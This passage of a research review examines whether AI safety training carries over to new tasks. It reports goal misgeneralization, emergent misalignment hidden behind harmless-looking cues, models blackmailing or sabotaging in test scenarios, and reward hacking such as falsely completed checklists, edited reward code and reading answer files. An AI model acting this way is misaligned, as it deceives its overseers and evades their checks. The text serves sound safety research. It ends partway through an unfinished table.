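| Examples in context | Probability of the shortcut disposition |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 6 | 42% |
| 7 | 69% |
| 10 | 98% |

A tester who tried three examples would find little to worry about. Better safety training would help less than expected, because the evidence from each example multiplies. Even if training cut the prior to one in a million, the probability would still pass 50% at the thirteenth example. An example of a job done properly could cancel an example of a shortcut. An agent with stored memory, though, carries the count from one session to the next.

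A prior of exactly zero would be different, because no amount of evidence can raise it. This is an argument for filtering data over training a model to refuse. Genewein and colleagues say that a substantially new task may require changing the weights, but that it is hard to tell what counts as substantially new for a large model. An agent might combine pieces that remained after filtering into the behavior its developer filtered out.

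### How well the Bayesian account predicts real models

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a version of this calculation on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. They used five personas that the model would not normally adopt, including psychopathy and narcissism. Each prompt contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions with answers that fitted the persona, and they measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way. They also steered the model toward or away from the persona. Their formula for the odds $o$ of the persona is

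$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $m$ is the strength of steering, and $b$ reflects the prior. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ set the effects of steering and of examples, and $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less than earlier ones.

The formula's predictions for data left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior. For the switching point, the number of examples at which the persona became more likely than not, the correlation was 0.97. Two other small models gave similar results, and the lowest correlation was 0.91, for the switching point in one of them. The larger Llama-3.1-70B also followed the formula closely (0.98), but took on the personas after only a few examples.

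In the shortcut example, every case counts fully, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. If later examples were discounted with $\alpha = 0.5$, the first would still count three to one, but it would take 40 examples instead of seven to pass 50%. The change would still be fairly sudden, so a test that stopped at 20 examples could miss it.

In the formula, steering has the same effect as changing the prior. Steering a model away from a persona therefore raises the number of examples needed to bring the persona out, but enough examples can still do it. Very strong steering did not help either, because it pushed the answers toward chance.

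These correlations are impressive but cover less than they might seem to. Bigelow and colleagues held out some steering strengths but no whole personas, so the formula predicts how a known disposition responds after someone has measured it. A developer could not use it to find a disposition that nobody had thought of. It also describes average behavior on questions with two answers, which is quite different from an office agent's work. Related formulas in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) give wider support, because they accurately predicted when examples would bring back behaviors that safety training had suppressed.

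A good fit to the Bayesian account does not show that a model literally performs Bayesian inference. The statistics paper *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples doesn't matter. Roughly, this property means that before new evidence arrives, the learner's probabilities must not imply that its predictions will drift in a particular direction. The Bayesian account is probably best treated as a good approximation of how a model combines examples.

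### Context as a temporary change of weights

A rival account starts from the computation inside the model. Gradient descent, the usual method of training, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a simplified attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in the text, can reproduce one such step. For $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, a linear model with weights $W$, and a step size $\eta$, the step replaces $W$ with

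$$W + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i}(y_i - W x_i)\,x_i^{\top}.$$

Small attention-only networks trained on many regression problems either arrived at this construction or behaved much like it. The researchers expected this construction to explain only part of in-context learning in full-sized models. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) disputes the details, arguing that transformers use a faster method that also takes account of the curvature of the error.

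Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved something more general. In a transformer, an attention layer passes its output to a feedforward network, whose first set of weights is $W$. Let $A(C,x)$ be the attention output for a query $x$ with context $C$, and $A(x)$ the output without it. Leaving out some connections that their full proof includes, the model gives the same result without the context if $W$ changes by

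$$\Delta W = \frac{W\left[A(C,x)-A(x)\right]A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying $W + \Delta W$ by $A(x)$ gives $W A(C,x)$, exactly the value the network would get with the context present. The network's weights never actually change, and each query needs a different $\Delta W$. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the results with the context and with the updated weights agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to more realistic transformer blocks, and also tests it on simple regression.

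On this account, fixing a model's weights guarantees less than it seems to, because a long context can make the model behave like one with different weights. Testing the original weights on a question without that context does not cover this behavior. A developer could, however, calculate the weight update that the context implies and monitor it. Dherin and colleagues suggest that such monitoring might give early warning of hallucinations. It might also show whether a context had moved the model outside a set of weights known to be safe, like the region that Anisimov and colleagues compute, although someone would first have to establish such a region for a language model.

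The two accounts are compatible, since one describes how evidence adds up and the other describes how a network could process it. In both, safety training sets only a starting point for the system's behavior, either a prior or a set of weights, and the context then shifts that behavior.

### Guarantees that average over tasks

Generalization bounds take a different approach. They limit how often a trained system will fail on new cases, whatever happens inside it. Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, and Amit and Meir (2018), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, proved bounds for systems that learn across tasks. Let $R(T)$ be the system's error rate on task $T$ after it has learned from that task's examples. In outline, with high probability,

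$$\mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\left[R(T)\right] \;\le\; \hat{R} + \varepsilon_{\text{examples}} + \varepsilon_{\text{tasks}}.$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the average error measured on the training tasks. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{examples}}$ shrinks as the number of examples per task grows, and $\varepsilon_{\text{tasks}}$ shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The error could be a safety violation, provided someone can recognize and label violations. The bound would then cover tasks the system had never encountered, which an ordinary test of a specialized model does not.

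The number of tasks tested often limits how tight a guarantee can be. Suppose testers draw tasks at random from $p(T)$ and measure the violation rate on each one exactly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives the margin they must add to the measured average to be 95% confident that the true average is no higher. With 100 tasks the margin is 12 percentage points, and with 10,000 it is 1.2. Sharper inequalities give smaller margins when violations are rare, but asking a thousand questions about one task still can't replace testing a variety of tasks.

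Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, derived a related result for in-context learning in a simplified transformer. They split the transformer's error into the gap between the trained model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor has. Uncertainty about which type of task the model faces falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. An agent may therefore need very little experience to work out that it is in a lax firm.

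All these guarantees concern averages, which can hide dangerous tasks. For a violation rate $R(T)$, which is never negative, Markov's inequality states that

$$P\left(R(T) \ge a\right) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[R(T)]}{a}.$$

With an average violation rate of 1% and $a = 10\%$, the right-hand side is $0.01/0.10 = 0.1$. One task in ten could therefore have a violation rate of 10%, if the other nine have none. With the same average, the system could also break the rules every time on one task in a hundred, such as paying suppliers in the case of an office agent.

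Ortega and colleagues make the same criticism of ordinary meta-training, that minimizing the average loss ignores how losses vary between tasks. They suggest training more often on the tasks where the system does badly. This could reduce the worst failures, but only among tasks the developer can generate.

### Why the guarantees stop at the task distribution

Suppose no training task involved ordering solvents. In one possible world, a safety rule forbids ordering them without a second signature. In another, the rule requires ordering them immediately, without waiting for a signature. The two worlds are identical on every task in $p(T)$, so they give the same training data, the same trained system and the same bound. But whatever the system does when somebody asks for solvent, it breaks the rule in one of the worlds. So no bound calculated from the training tasks alone can rule out a violation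 on this task.

Extra assumptions can extend a guarantee somewhat. If no task is more than $k$ times as common in use as in $p(T)$, the average violation rate in use is at most $k$ times the rate under $p(T)$. If one type of task grows from 1% to 30% of an agent's work, $k$ is 30, and a guarantee of at most 1% violations weakens to at most 30%. No finite $k$ exists for a task that never occurred in training, and Tang and colleagues' bound for preference training also fails for such tasks.

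Ortega and colleagues point out that the usual theory assumes a fixed distribution of tasks, an assumption they call restrictive and unrealistic. Learning during deployment makes a change in that distribution harder to avoid, because as the office agent gains skills, people will give it work they would not have given it in its first week. The results may also be hard to forecast, since small early differences can grow (chaos) or leave a system in one of several stable patterns (multiple attractors).

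### Learned goals

Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a system outside its task distribution might work competently toward the wrong goal, rather than simply make mistakes. Training searches for a network that scores well on the outer objective. On varied tasks, a network may score well by running its own search, so training may produce a network that is itself an optimizer, with an inner objective. But training selects the network by its behavior on the training tasks. If two inner objectives lead to the same behavior on those tasks, training does not directly favor the one the developer wanted.

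Suppose the purchasing software in every simulated firm rejected orders without approval. An agent that aimed to follow the firm's rules and an agent that aimed to get orders through would both have asked for approval. They would behave differently at the first real firm whose software did not check for approval. In the worst case that Hubinger and colleagues describe, an agent would understand that it was in training and behave well to keep its own objective.

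The main objection is that a network can perform well without containing anything like an optimizer with a goal. It might instead have many learned habits, which would fail in unrelated ways in new situations but would not work together toward an unwanted goal. Even if inner optimizers do arise, a harmful objective is not necessarily likely just because many objectives fit the training data, since training may favor some solutions over others.

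von Oswald and colleagues answer part of this objection. They describe their small transformers as learned optimizers of the kind Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, and could write down the inner objective. It was to fit the examples in the prompt, which is what the outer objective called for. Their work is good evidence that training can produce an inner optimizer, but gives no example of one with a conflicting goal. The Bayes-optimality results do not settle the matter either. A fully trained meta-learner behaves optimally on its training tasks, so any difference in goals would appear only on other tasks, which the bounds do not cover.

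### The NIST proof about fixed safeguards

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev. According to NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model*, no finite set of guardrails is robust against every prompt designed to get around them. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics.

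Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, begins with a policy and the set of prompts that it blocks. This set is infinite if prompts can have any length, since adding a harmless opening to a forbidden prompt gives another forbidden prompt. Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof of it. The argument then runs as follows:

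1. Take the statement "every program that prints prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
2. Write a program that goes through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some $x$, and then prints that $x$.
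3. This program needs a fixed amount of code plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$. For a large enough $n$, it is shorter than $n$ bits.
4. If it ever printed a prompt $x$, a program shorter than $n$ bits would have printed $x$, and the statement that the checker had just accepted would be false. So the checker never accepts such a proof, although many of the statements are true.

The argument shows that no such checker can prove every truth about prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will therefore evade any policy, but that conclusion needs a further step. The unprovable statements concern the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a filter can recognize a request for a bomb recipe without computing that length. The prompts in the argument are also, by definition, ones that the policy blocks. A guardrail that refused every prompt would be finite and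 impossible to evade, but useless, so a proof that useful guardrails must fail would have to define usefulness.

Vassilev's second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite. Someone with unlimited time could sort them all, but in practice nobody has the resources.

The proof also does not establish how common successful attacks are, how hard they are to find or how much harm they do. Nothing in it depends on learning, so it would apply equally to meta-learners and to other systems, such as a chatbot that never adapted.

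NIST recommends constant red-teaming, continual updates to guardrails, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The advice is sensible even without the proof, because attackers keep finding new prompts. An office agent that keeps notes would need even more frequent checks, because a prompt that failed on Monday might work on Friday even if the guardrails haven't changed.

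## Training experiments on whether safety carries over to new tasks

Hubinger and colleagues predicted that a trained system could stay competent in new situations while working toward the wrong goal. Experiments can check this by training a model on some tasks, testing it on others, and measuring its ability and conduct separately.

### Ability without the intended goal

The first demonstrations came from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

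The reward was correct during training, but running to the end and getting the coin earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in training separated the two goals. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system's ability carries over to a new setting but the intended goal does not.

The agent had trained on many software-generated CoinRun layouts, but that variety did not help because the coin's position never varied. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is encouraging for a developer who knows which feature to vary, but a new task may differ from the old ones in ways nobody thought of.

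In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found the same failure in systems that learn while in use. One agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed with every episode. In training, a partner often showed it the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. The researchers then gave it a partner that always took a wrong route. The agent received its rewards as inputs, so it had the information to notice the mistake, but it followed the partner anyway and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

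This matters for meta-learners because the agent's fast learning still worked. It copied the new route accurately, but had learned to learn from its partner rather than from its rewards. An office agent that had learned to pick up procedures from experienced staff might likewise copy a colleague who routinely skips approvals.

Another of their agents never stopped learning. It earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As it became more skilled, it usually cleared the whole forest, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees alone. Early in training, it had no reason to hold back because it was too unskilled to do much damage. Its progress changed the task distribution, as the office agent's progress might.

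Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

### Safety learned on one kind of task

In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning on simulated workflows. Each task's instructions state a rule, such as a limit on the use of an outside service. The software lets the agent break the rule, and breaking it earns more reward.

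Let $V(\tau)$ be the reward for a complete run $\tau$, and let $C$ be the set of runs that follow the rules. Shen accepted a task only if it met two conditions. One run in $C$ had to complete the job, so that nobody could blame violations on an impossible task. A rule-breaking run $\tau_s$ also had to earn more than any run in $C$ could:

$$\max_{\tau \in C} V(\tau) \;\le\; U \;<\; V(\tau_s),$$

where $U$ is the best reward possible within the rules or a proven upper limit on it. In testing, Shen counted a "certified profitable violation" only if a run broke a rule at some point and earned more than this limit. The count therefore leaves out breaches that did not pay, and it does not depend on another model's opinion of what happened.

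Shen compared a task-trained model, which received reward only for its work, with a safety-trained model, which also lost a fixed amount of reward, $\lambda = 1$, for any run that contained a violation. In theory, this penalty makes following the rules the best strategy whenever $\lambda$ is larger than the extra reward any violation could bring. The safety-trained model received no examples of good conduct and no explanation of the rules.

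In one task, the agent could finish more jobs by exceeding its allowance of outside requests. The original model committed certified profitable violations in 12.5% of runs, compared with 70.8% after task training and zero after safety training. The safety-trained model also did more real work than the original when it had full permission, so doing less work does not explain its lack of violations.

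To test transfer, Shen trained both models only on Validation, a task in which an agent repairs software and publishes evidence that the repair works. The shortcut is to raise the reported score without doing the repair. Shen then tested the models on Allocation, where the agent assigns resources and the shortcut is to use more than it is allowed. On 32 new instances of Allocation, the task-trained model committed certified profitable violations in 45.2% of runs and the safety-trained model in 27.4%.

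Some of the safety carried over to Allocation, but much of it did not. The safety-trained model broke no rules in 48 attempts on Validation under restricted permission, but on Allocation it still broke them for profit in 17 of 62 runs (27.4%). The comparison model did so in 28 of 62 runs (45.2%). The two models were trained separately, so the difference between them does not measure how much one model improved. If the runs were independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference would be 1 to 34 percentage points. This is decent evidence that the safety training had some effect on the new task, though the size of that effect is uncertain.

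The amount of transfer also varied with the new task. Models trained on resource tasks were tested on release workflows in which the rules about evidence changed partway through. The task-trained model finished the job without any violation in 53.1% of runs, compared with 89.1% for the safety-trained model. In a workflow where both evidence rules and permissions changed, the safety-trained model's advantage was only 10.9 percentage points.

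One plausible explanation is that the model learned a general habit of checking the stated rules, along with narrower habits that suited only its training tasks. The experiment cannot separate the two. It also tests whether a model obeys unfamiliar rules stated in its instructions, but an office agent will meet expectations that nobody has written down. Finally, the penalty requires software that detects every violation, which is possible in a simulated workflow but unlikely in a real office.

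Shortcuts also spread easily in these experiments. When only 25% of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, a model trained for task reward alone reached a rule-breaking rate of 97.9% on the outside-request task after 128 updates. Developers therefore can't assume that bad training tasks will do little harm if most of the tasks are sound.

### Values taught before the task

Another approach is to try to give a model good values before it learns any particular job. In alignment midtraining, developers take a model that has finished most of its pretraining and train it on documents about how an AI should behave. They hope these values will guide the model in situations that later training does not cover.

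Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, reported large benefits from a similar method. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and made about 1% of the training text synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act well. They then had the models choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. The documents reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%. On questions from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no documents, the share fell from 40% to 6%. After fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behavior, the model trained on the documents still chose badly less often than the ordinary model, 9% of the time against 34%.

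*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reported less favorable results. It used models of up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of midtraining text. In its main setting, Dispatch, a model assigns trading crews to voyages in an invented world. The model can pick the cheapest crew or follow a charter, a set of rules about which crews qualify and whose turn it is.

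The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, their largest model, on 190 million tokens of text about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the charter's choice. In tests where the two differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained on documents about maximizing profit picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Midtraining thus determined how the model resolved the kind of ambiguity that the CoinRun agent resolved wrongly.

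Then Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the right answer was the cheapest crew rather than the one chosen under the charter. The charter model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking an agent about its values could therefore fail to reveal such a change.

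The few examples that distinguished the two motives could outweigh so much text because the other 8,028 fit both equally well and gave the model no evidence about which to adopt. In CoinRun, a small share of the data also had a large effect, but in the opposite direction. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the levels was enough to show the agent what the reward was for.

Transfer was also inconsistent when all the fine-tuning examples favored the charter. The examples used five of its seven clauses, and the other two appeared only in the midtraining documents. Midtraining raised correct use of those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in the smaller Gemma-3-27B. The gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them. In a second setting with an invented programming language, use of the rules missing from the fine-tuning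 examples fell as fine-tuning went on.

The two studies differ in at least three ways that could explain their results. Tice and colleagues added their documents throughout pretraining, while Baines and colleagues added theirs afterward. Baines and colleagues also introduced contradictions on purpose, whereas the later training used by Tice and colleagues was not designed to contradict the documents. Finally, the tests differed, and choosing between two described actions is closer to the stories in the documents than assigning crews is.

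OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) suggests that the choice of test matters. OpenAI trained models about the size of its o4-mini on the documents that Tice and colleagues published, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. On the original scenario questions, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did better than one trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The two scored about the same on most tests in realistic conversations, and their average results on the agent tests did not differ significantly. The experiment used only one kind of midtraining data and no safety training afterward, so it does not rule out better versions. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat the fall from 45% to 9% as a forecast for an office agent.

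Baines and colleagues did only one training run for most of their conditions, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

### Emergent misalignment and fixes that hide it

Bad behavior learned on one task can carry over to unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. When asked questions that had nothing to do with code, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and examples placed in a prompt can also produce it. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code did not cause it, and apparently neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for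 teaching. This suggests that the model was learning something about the assistant's character as well as about code.

To counter the effect, developers can mix the bad examples with harmless ones, train on harmless examples afterward, or change the prompts so that the bad behavior looks acceptable. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested all three, first with standard questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" and then with the same questions plus a cue from the training data. For the first two fixes in the table, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code. For the third, it was a note that the answer was for a class.

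| Fix for training on insecure code | Model | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix 20% insecure code with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Train on 10,000 harmless examples afterward | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Present the code as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

All three fixes appear to work on the standard questions. With the cue, serious misalignment remains after mixing harmless data into the training, but only a little remains when the model is trained on harmless data afterward. The result for teaching material varies by model, and GPT-4o gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the same cue.

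The cues that trigger misaligned answers can be harmless in themselves. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for poisoned fish dishes and the rest safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A tester who didn't know about the fish recipes would have little reason to try that question.

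Anthropic has used one version of the third fix, inoculation prompting, in training its production models, which makes it especially important. The developer adds an instruction that accounts for the bad behavior, so that the model is less likely to learn it as a general trait. Dubiński and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training GPT-4.1 on insecure code. The resulting models also gave misaligned answers under the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on models trained on secure code. In other experiments, training a model on its own answers, as reinforcement learning normally does, often reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

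These fixes are still worth using because they usually reduce misaligned answers even when a cue is present, but it is hard to know what misaligned behavior remains. An office agent's context fills with templates, code, old messages and its own notes, any of which might resemble a bad part of its training data. A short test with a clean prompt would contain few such cues.

### Reasons in place of rules

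A developer could also teach a model why some conduct is right. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, mostly favors cultivating good judgment over giving a model clear rules and procedures. It keeps some absolute prohibitions, which it calls hard constraints, but explains the reasons for them too. Anthropic argues that rules may not cover every situation, and compares Claude to an experienced professional whom people trust to use judgment instead of a checklist.

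The split purchase that could get past a shield shows the appeal of this argument. An agent that understood the purpose of the firm's approval limit, which is to stop anyone from spending large sums unchecked, would have a reason not to split the order. But judgment is harder to test. Shen could certify violations because each task had an exact boundary, and "use good judgment" has no such boundary.

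The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model did so in 22% of cases. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the training responses also included reasoning about the ethics of the choice.

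The next experiment used conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. This data looked much less like the test, but three million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of the scenarios with ethical reasoning. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios close to the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

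This is good evidence that examples of correct actions are not enough, but it is less clear that the reasons made the difference. The better responses came from a model with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to leave final decisions to people, so they may have differed in more than their reasoning. In the advice data, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution, which could have improved the answers in many ways at once. Without that step, the rate of bad behavior was 19%.

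Other experiments are only indirect evidence on this question. Shen got some transfer from a penalty alone, so a model does not need reasons to carry safety over to a new task. Baines and colleagues found weak transfer, but this is not strong evidence against giving reasons, because their charter is mostly a procedure with a series of tie-breaks. Someone who understood its egalitarian spirit still couldn't work out that a tie goes to the crew with more deferrals that quarter. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements beyond the training domains. This supports teaching broad traits, but the experiment did not compare that with teaching rules.

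Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. That later training rewarded harmless behavior, which agreed with the documents, so the result need not contradict that of Baines and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack (score well without doing what was wanted) in environments that encourage it. An office agent would be in such an environment if it kept learning where skipping approvals saved time and went unpunished.

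## Prompting experiments on models with fixed weights

An office agent could learn from the messages and records in its context, without further training, that skipping approvals is rewarded. Researchers can test for this by keeping a model's weights fixed, varying the text before a question, and comparing the answers. In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, this means holding the input $x$ constant and changing the state $z$. The question is often unrelated to the context, so a bad answer suggests a broad change in behavior, not just imitation of the preceding text.

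Since every condition uses the same weights, a consistent difference between the answers must come from the context. Outsiders can also run these experiments on commercial models they cannot retrain. The main weakness is that researchers often write the context themselves, including earlier answers attributed to the model, and the model may respond differently to these than to answers it actually gave.

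In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice inserted text that they did not write. They used harmless questions, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text in favor of the choice the model normally rejects. They then asked the model whether it had written everything itself. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text appeared, and never denied writing text that was its own. It also often returned to its usual answer without reporting anything odd. An experiment that gives a model an invented history may therefore understate how readily the model would continue a bad habit it had developed itself.

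### Reward hacking learned in context

One early experiment avoided this problem because the models produced their own histories. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave a model a task and told it what reward its attempt had earned. If the reward was low, they asked the model to reflect on how to do better and try again, with all its earlier attempts and reflections still in context. They tested whether this would lead to in-context reward hacking, which a model learns from feedback while its weights stay the same.

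They adapted five tasks from earlier work by Carson Denison and colleagues. In each, the model could earn a high reward only by doing something it shouldn't:

- agreeing with a user's philosophical views;
- giving weak poems a good score, to please a user who is applying to graduate school;
- reporting that a checklist for an expensive experiment is complete when it is not (two tasks, one of which adds a note that the user will check for false reports);
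- editing the code that calculates the model's own reward.

When given one attempt at the checklist task, without the note, GPT-4o-mini never cheated in 10,240 trials. GPT-4o cheated in 0.2% of trials and o1-mini in 1.1%. With repeated attempts and reflection, GPT-4o-mini cheated in 2% of runs, and the rates for the other models (GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview) reached as high as 97%. Extra attempts alone can't explain this increase, because a model with a 1.1% chance of cheating on each of ten independent attempts would cheat at least once only about 10% of the time. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini ever edited its reward code in these experiments.

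The setup pushed the models hard toward cheating, because no honest answer could score well and each one drew a request to do better. Office incentives are rarely that one-sided, although a manager who complained about every late order and never asked about approvals would come close. McKee-Reid and colleagues also note that many runs did not involve clear deception. Sometimes the model tried to complete the unfinished items on the checklist, even though the prompt said it was too late. Still, a tester who gave each model the checklist task only once would have concluded that it was almost always honest, and that conclusion would have been wrong a few attempts later, even though the weights had not changed.

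A lesson learned this way can also end up in the weights if a developer trains on the successful attempts. When McKee-Reid and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, the model later edited its own reward code in two of three training series, though very rarely. It never did so after training on successes from single attempts. The experiments were small, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Reward hacking in newer models

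Models released since then often cheat without rounds of reflection. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, the model has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty. A program checks only that every answer exists and has the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and made up a summary of the missing article. In another setting, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count, such as a colleague's.

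Every frontier model tested exploited such flaws at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least often. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks seems to be part of the cause. In four pairs of open models, the version with this training exploited flaws more often than the version without it, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was much larger in the coding settings (301%) than in the others (43%). Part of the increase may reflect ability, since some of the models without the training struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

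These results suggest that a single-attempt test would now detect more reward hacking than it would have in 2024. They do not repeat the 2024 experiment, because most of the settings give the model one task and no chance to learn from its score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tried telling models not to use the particular exploit in each setting. Reward hacking rates fell for all models except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, but the overall rate did not reach zero. In practice a developer could not write such specific instructions, because nobody would know all the exploits in advance.

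*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the 2024 design. Models played ten games of Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden five-letter word, and all the games stayed in one context. The models also had access to a set of files, one of which contained the answer. Software recorded each time a model opened that file, so the result did not depend on anyone's judgment of its behavior.

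Two of the five models never opened the file. The other three (GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) did, often only after several games, so a test that stopped after one or two would often have missed it. Once a model had used the file, it almost always used it again in later games. One would fear the same pattern in an office agent that discovers in its third week that the purchasing software accepts orders without approval.

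Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have opened this file out of something like curiosity, since the prompt did not forbid opening other files. That explanation is less convincing when a model opens the file for the fifth or sixth time. In related experiments with single games, an explicit ban on hacking made it less common but did not stop it. In a wider set of games, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited planted software bugs in 28% of runs, so a model's avoidance of one shortcut is weak evidence that it will avoid another.

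Mistaken feedback can have a similar effect even when the model has no files to find. *COBALT* (2026) studied coding models that could revise only their own programs in response to test results, some of which were wrong. It found that even the latest models often moved away from the correct solution to match the incorrect tests, and that training on examples with faulty feedback only partly fixed this.

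### Emergent misalignment from examples in a prompt

In all these experiments, the model learns a shortcut and then uses it on the same kind of task. Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found after fine-tuning, is more worrying because it spreads to unrelated tasks. In 2025, Nikita Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt could also cause it. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling the model to prioritize the context strengthened the misalignment.

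If harmful text could do this merely by being present, any agent that reads email or searches the web would be at risk. But the earlier prompts both exposed the model to harmful answers and presented those answers as the assistant's own, ending with a space for the assistant's next answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two factors in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. They presented sets of eight harmful answers, each set giving reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports, in two ways. In the demonstration version, the answers appeared as examples of how the assistant responds to users. In the document version, the same answers appeared word for word as excerpts to consult.

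They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions, using ten different sets of answers for each topic. Another model judged whether each response was coherent and misaligned.

| Harmful answers about | Presented as demonstrations | Presented as documents |
|---|---|---|
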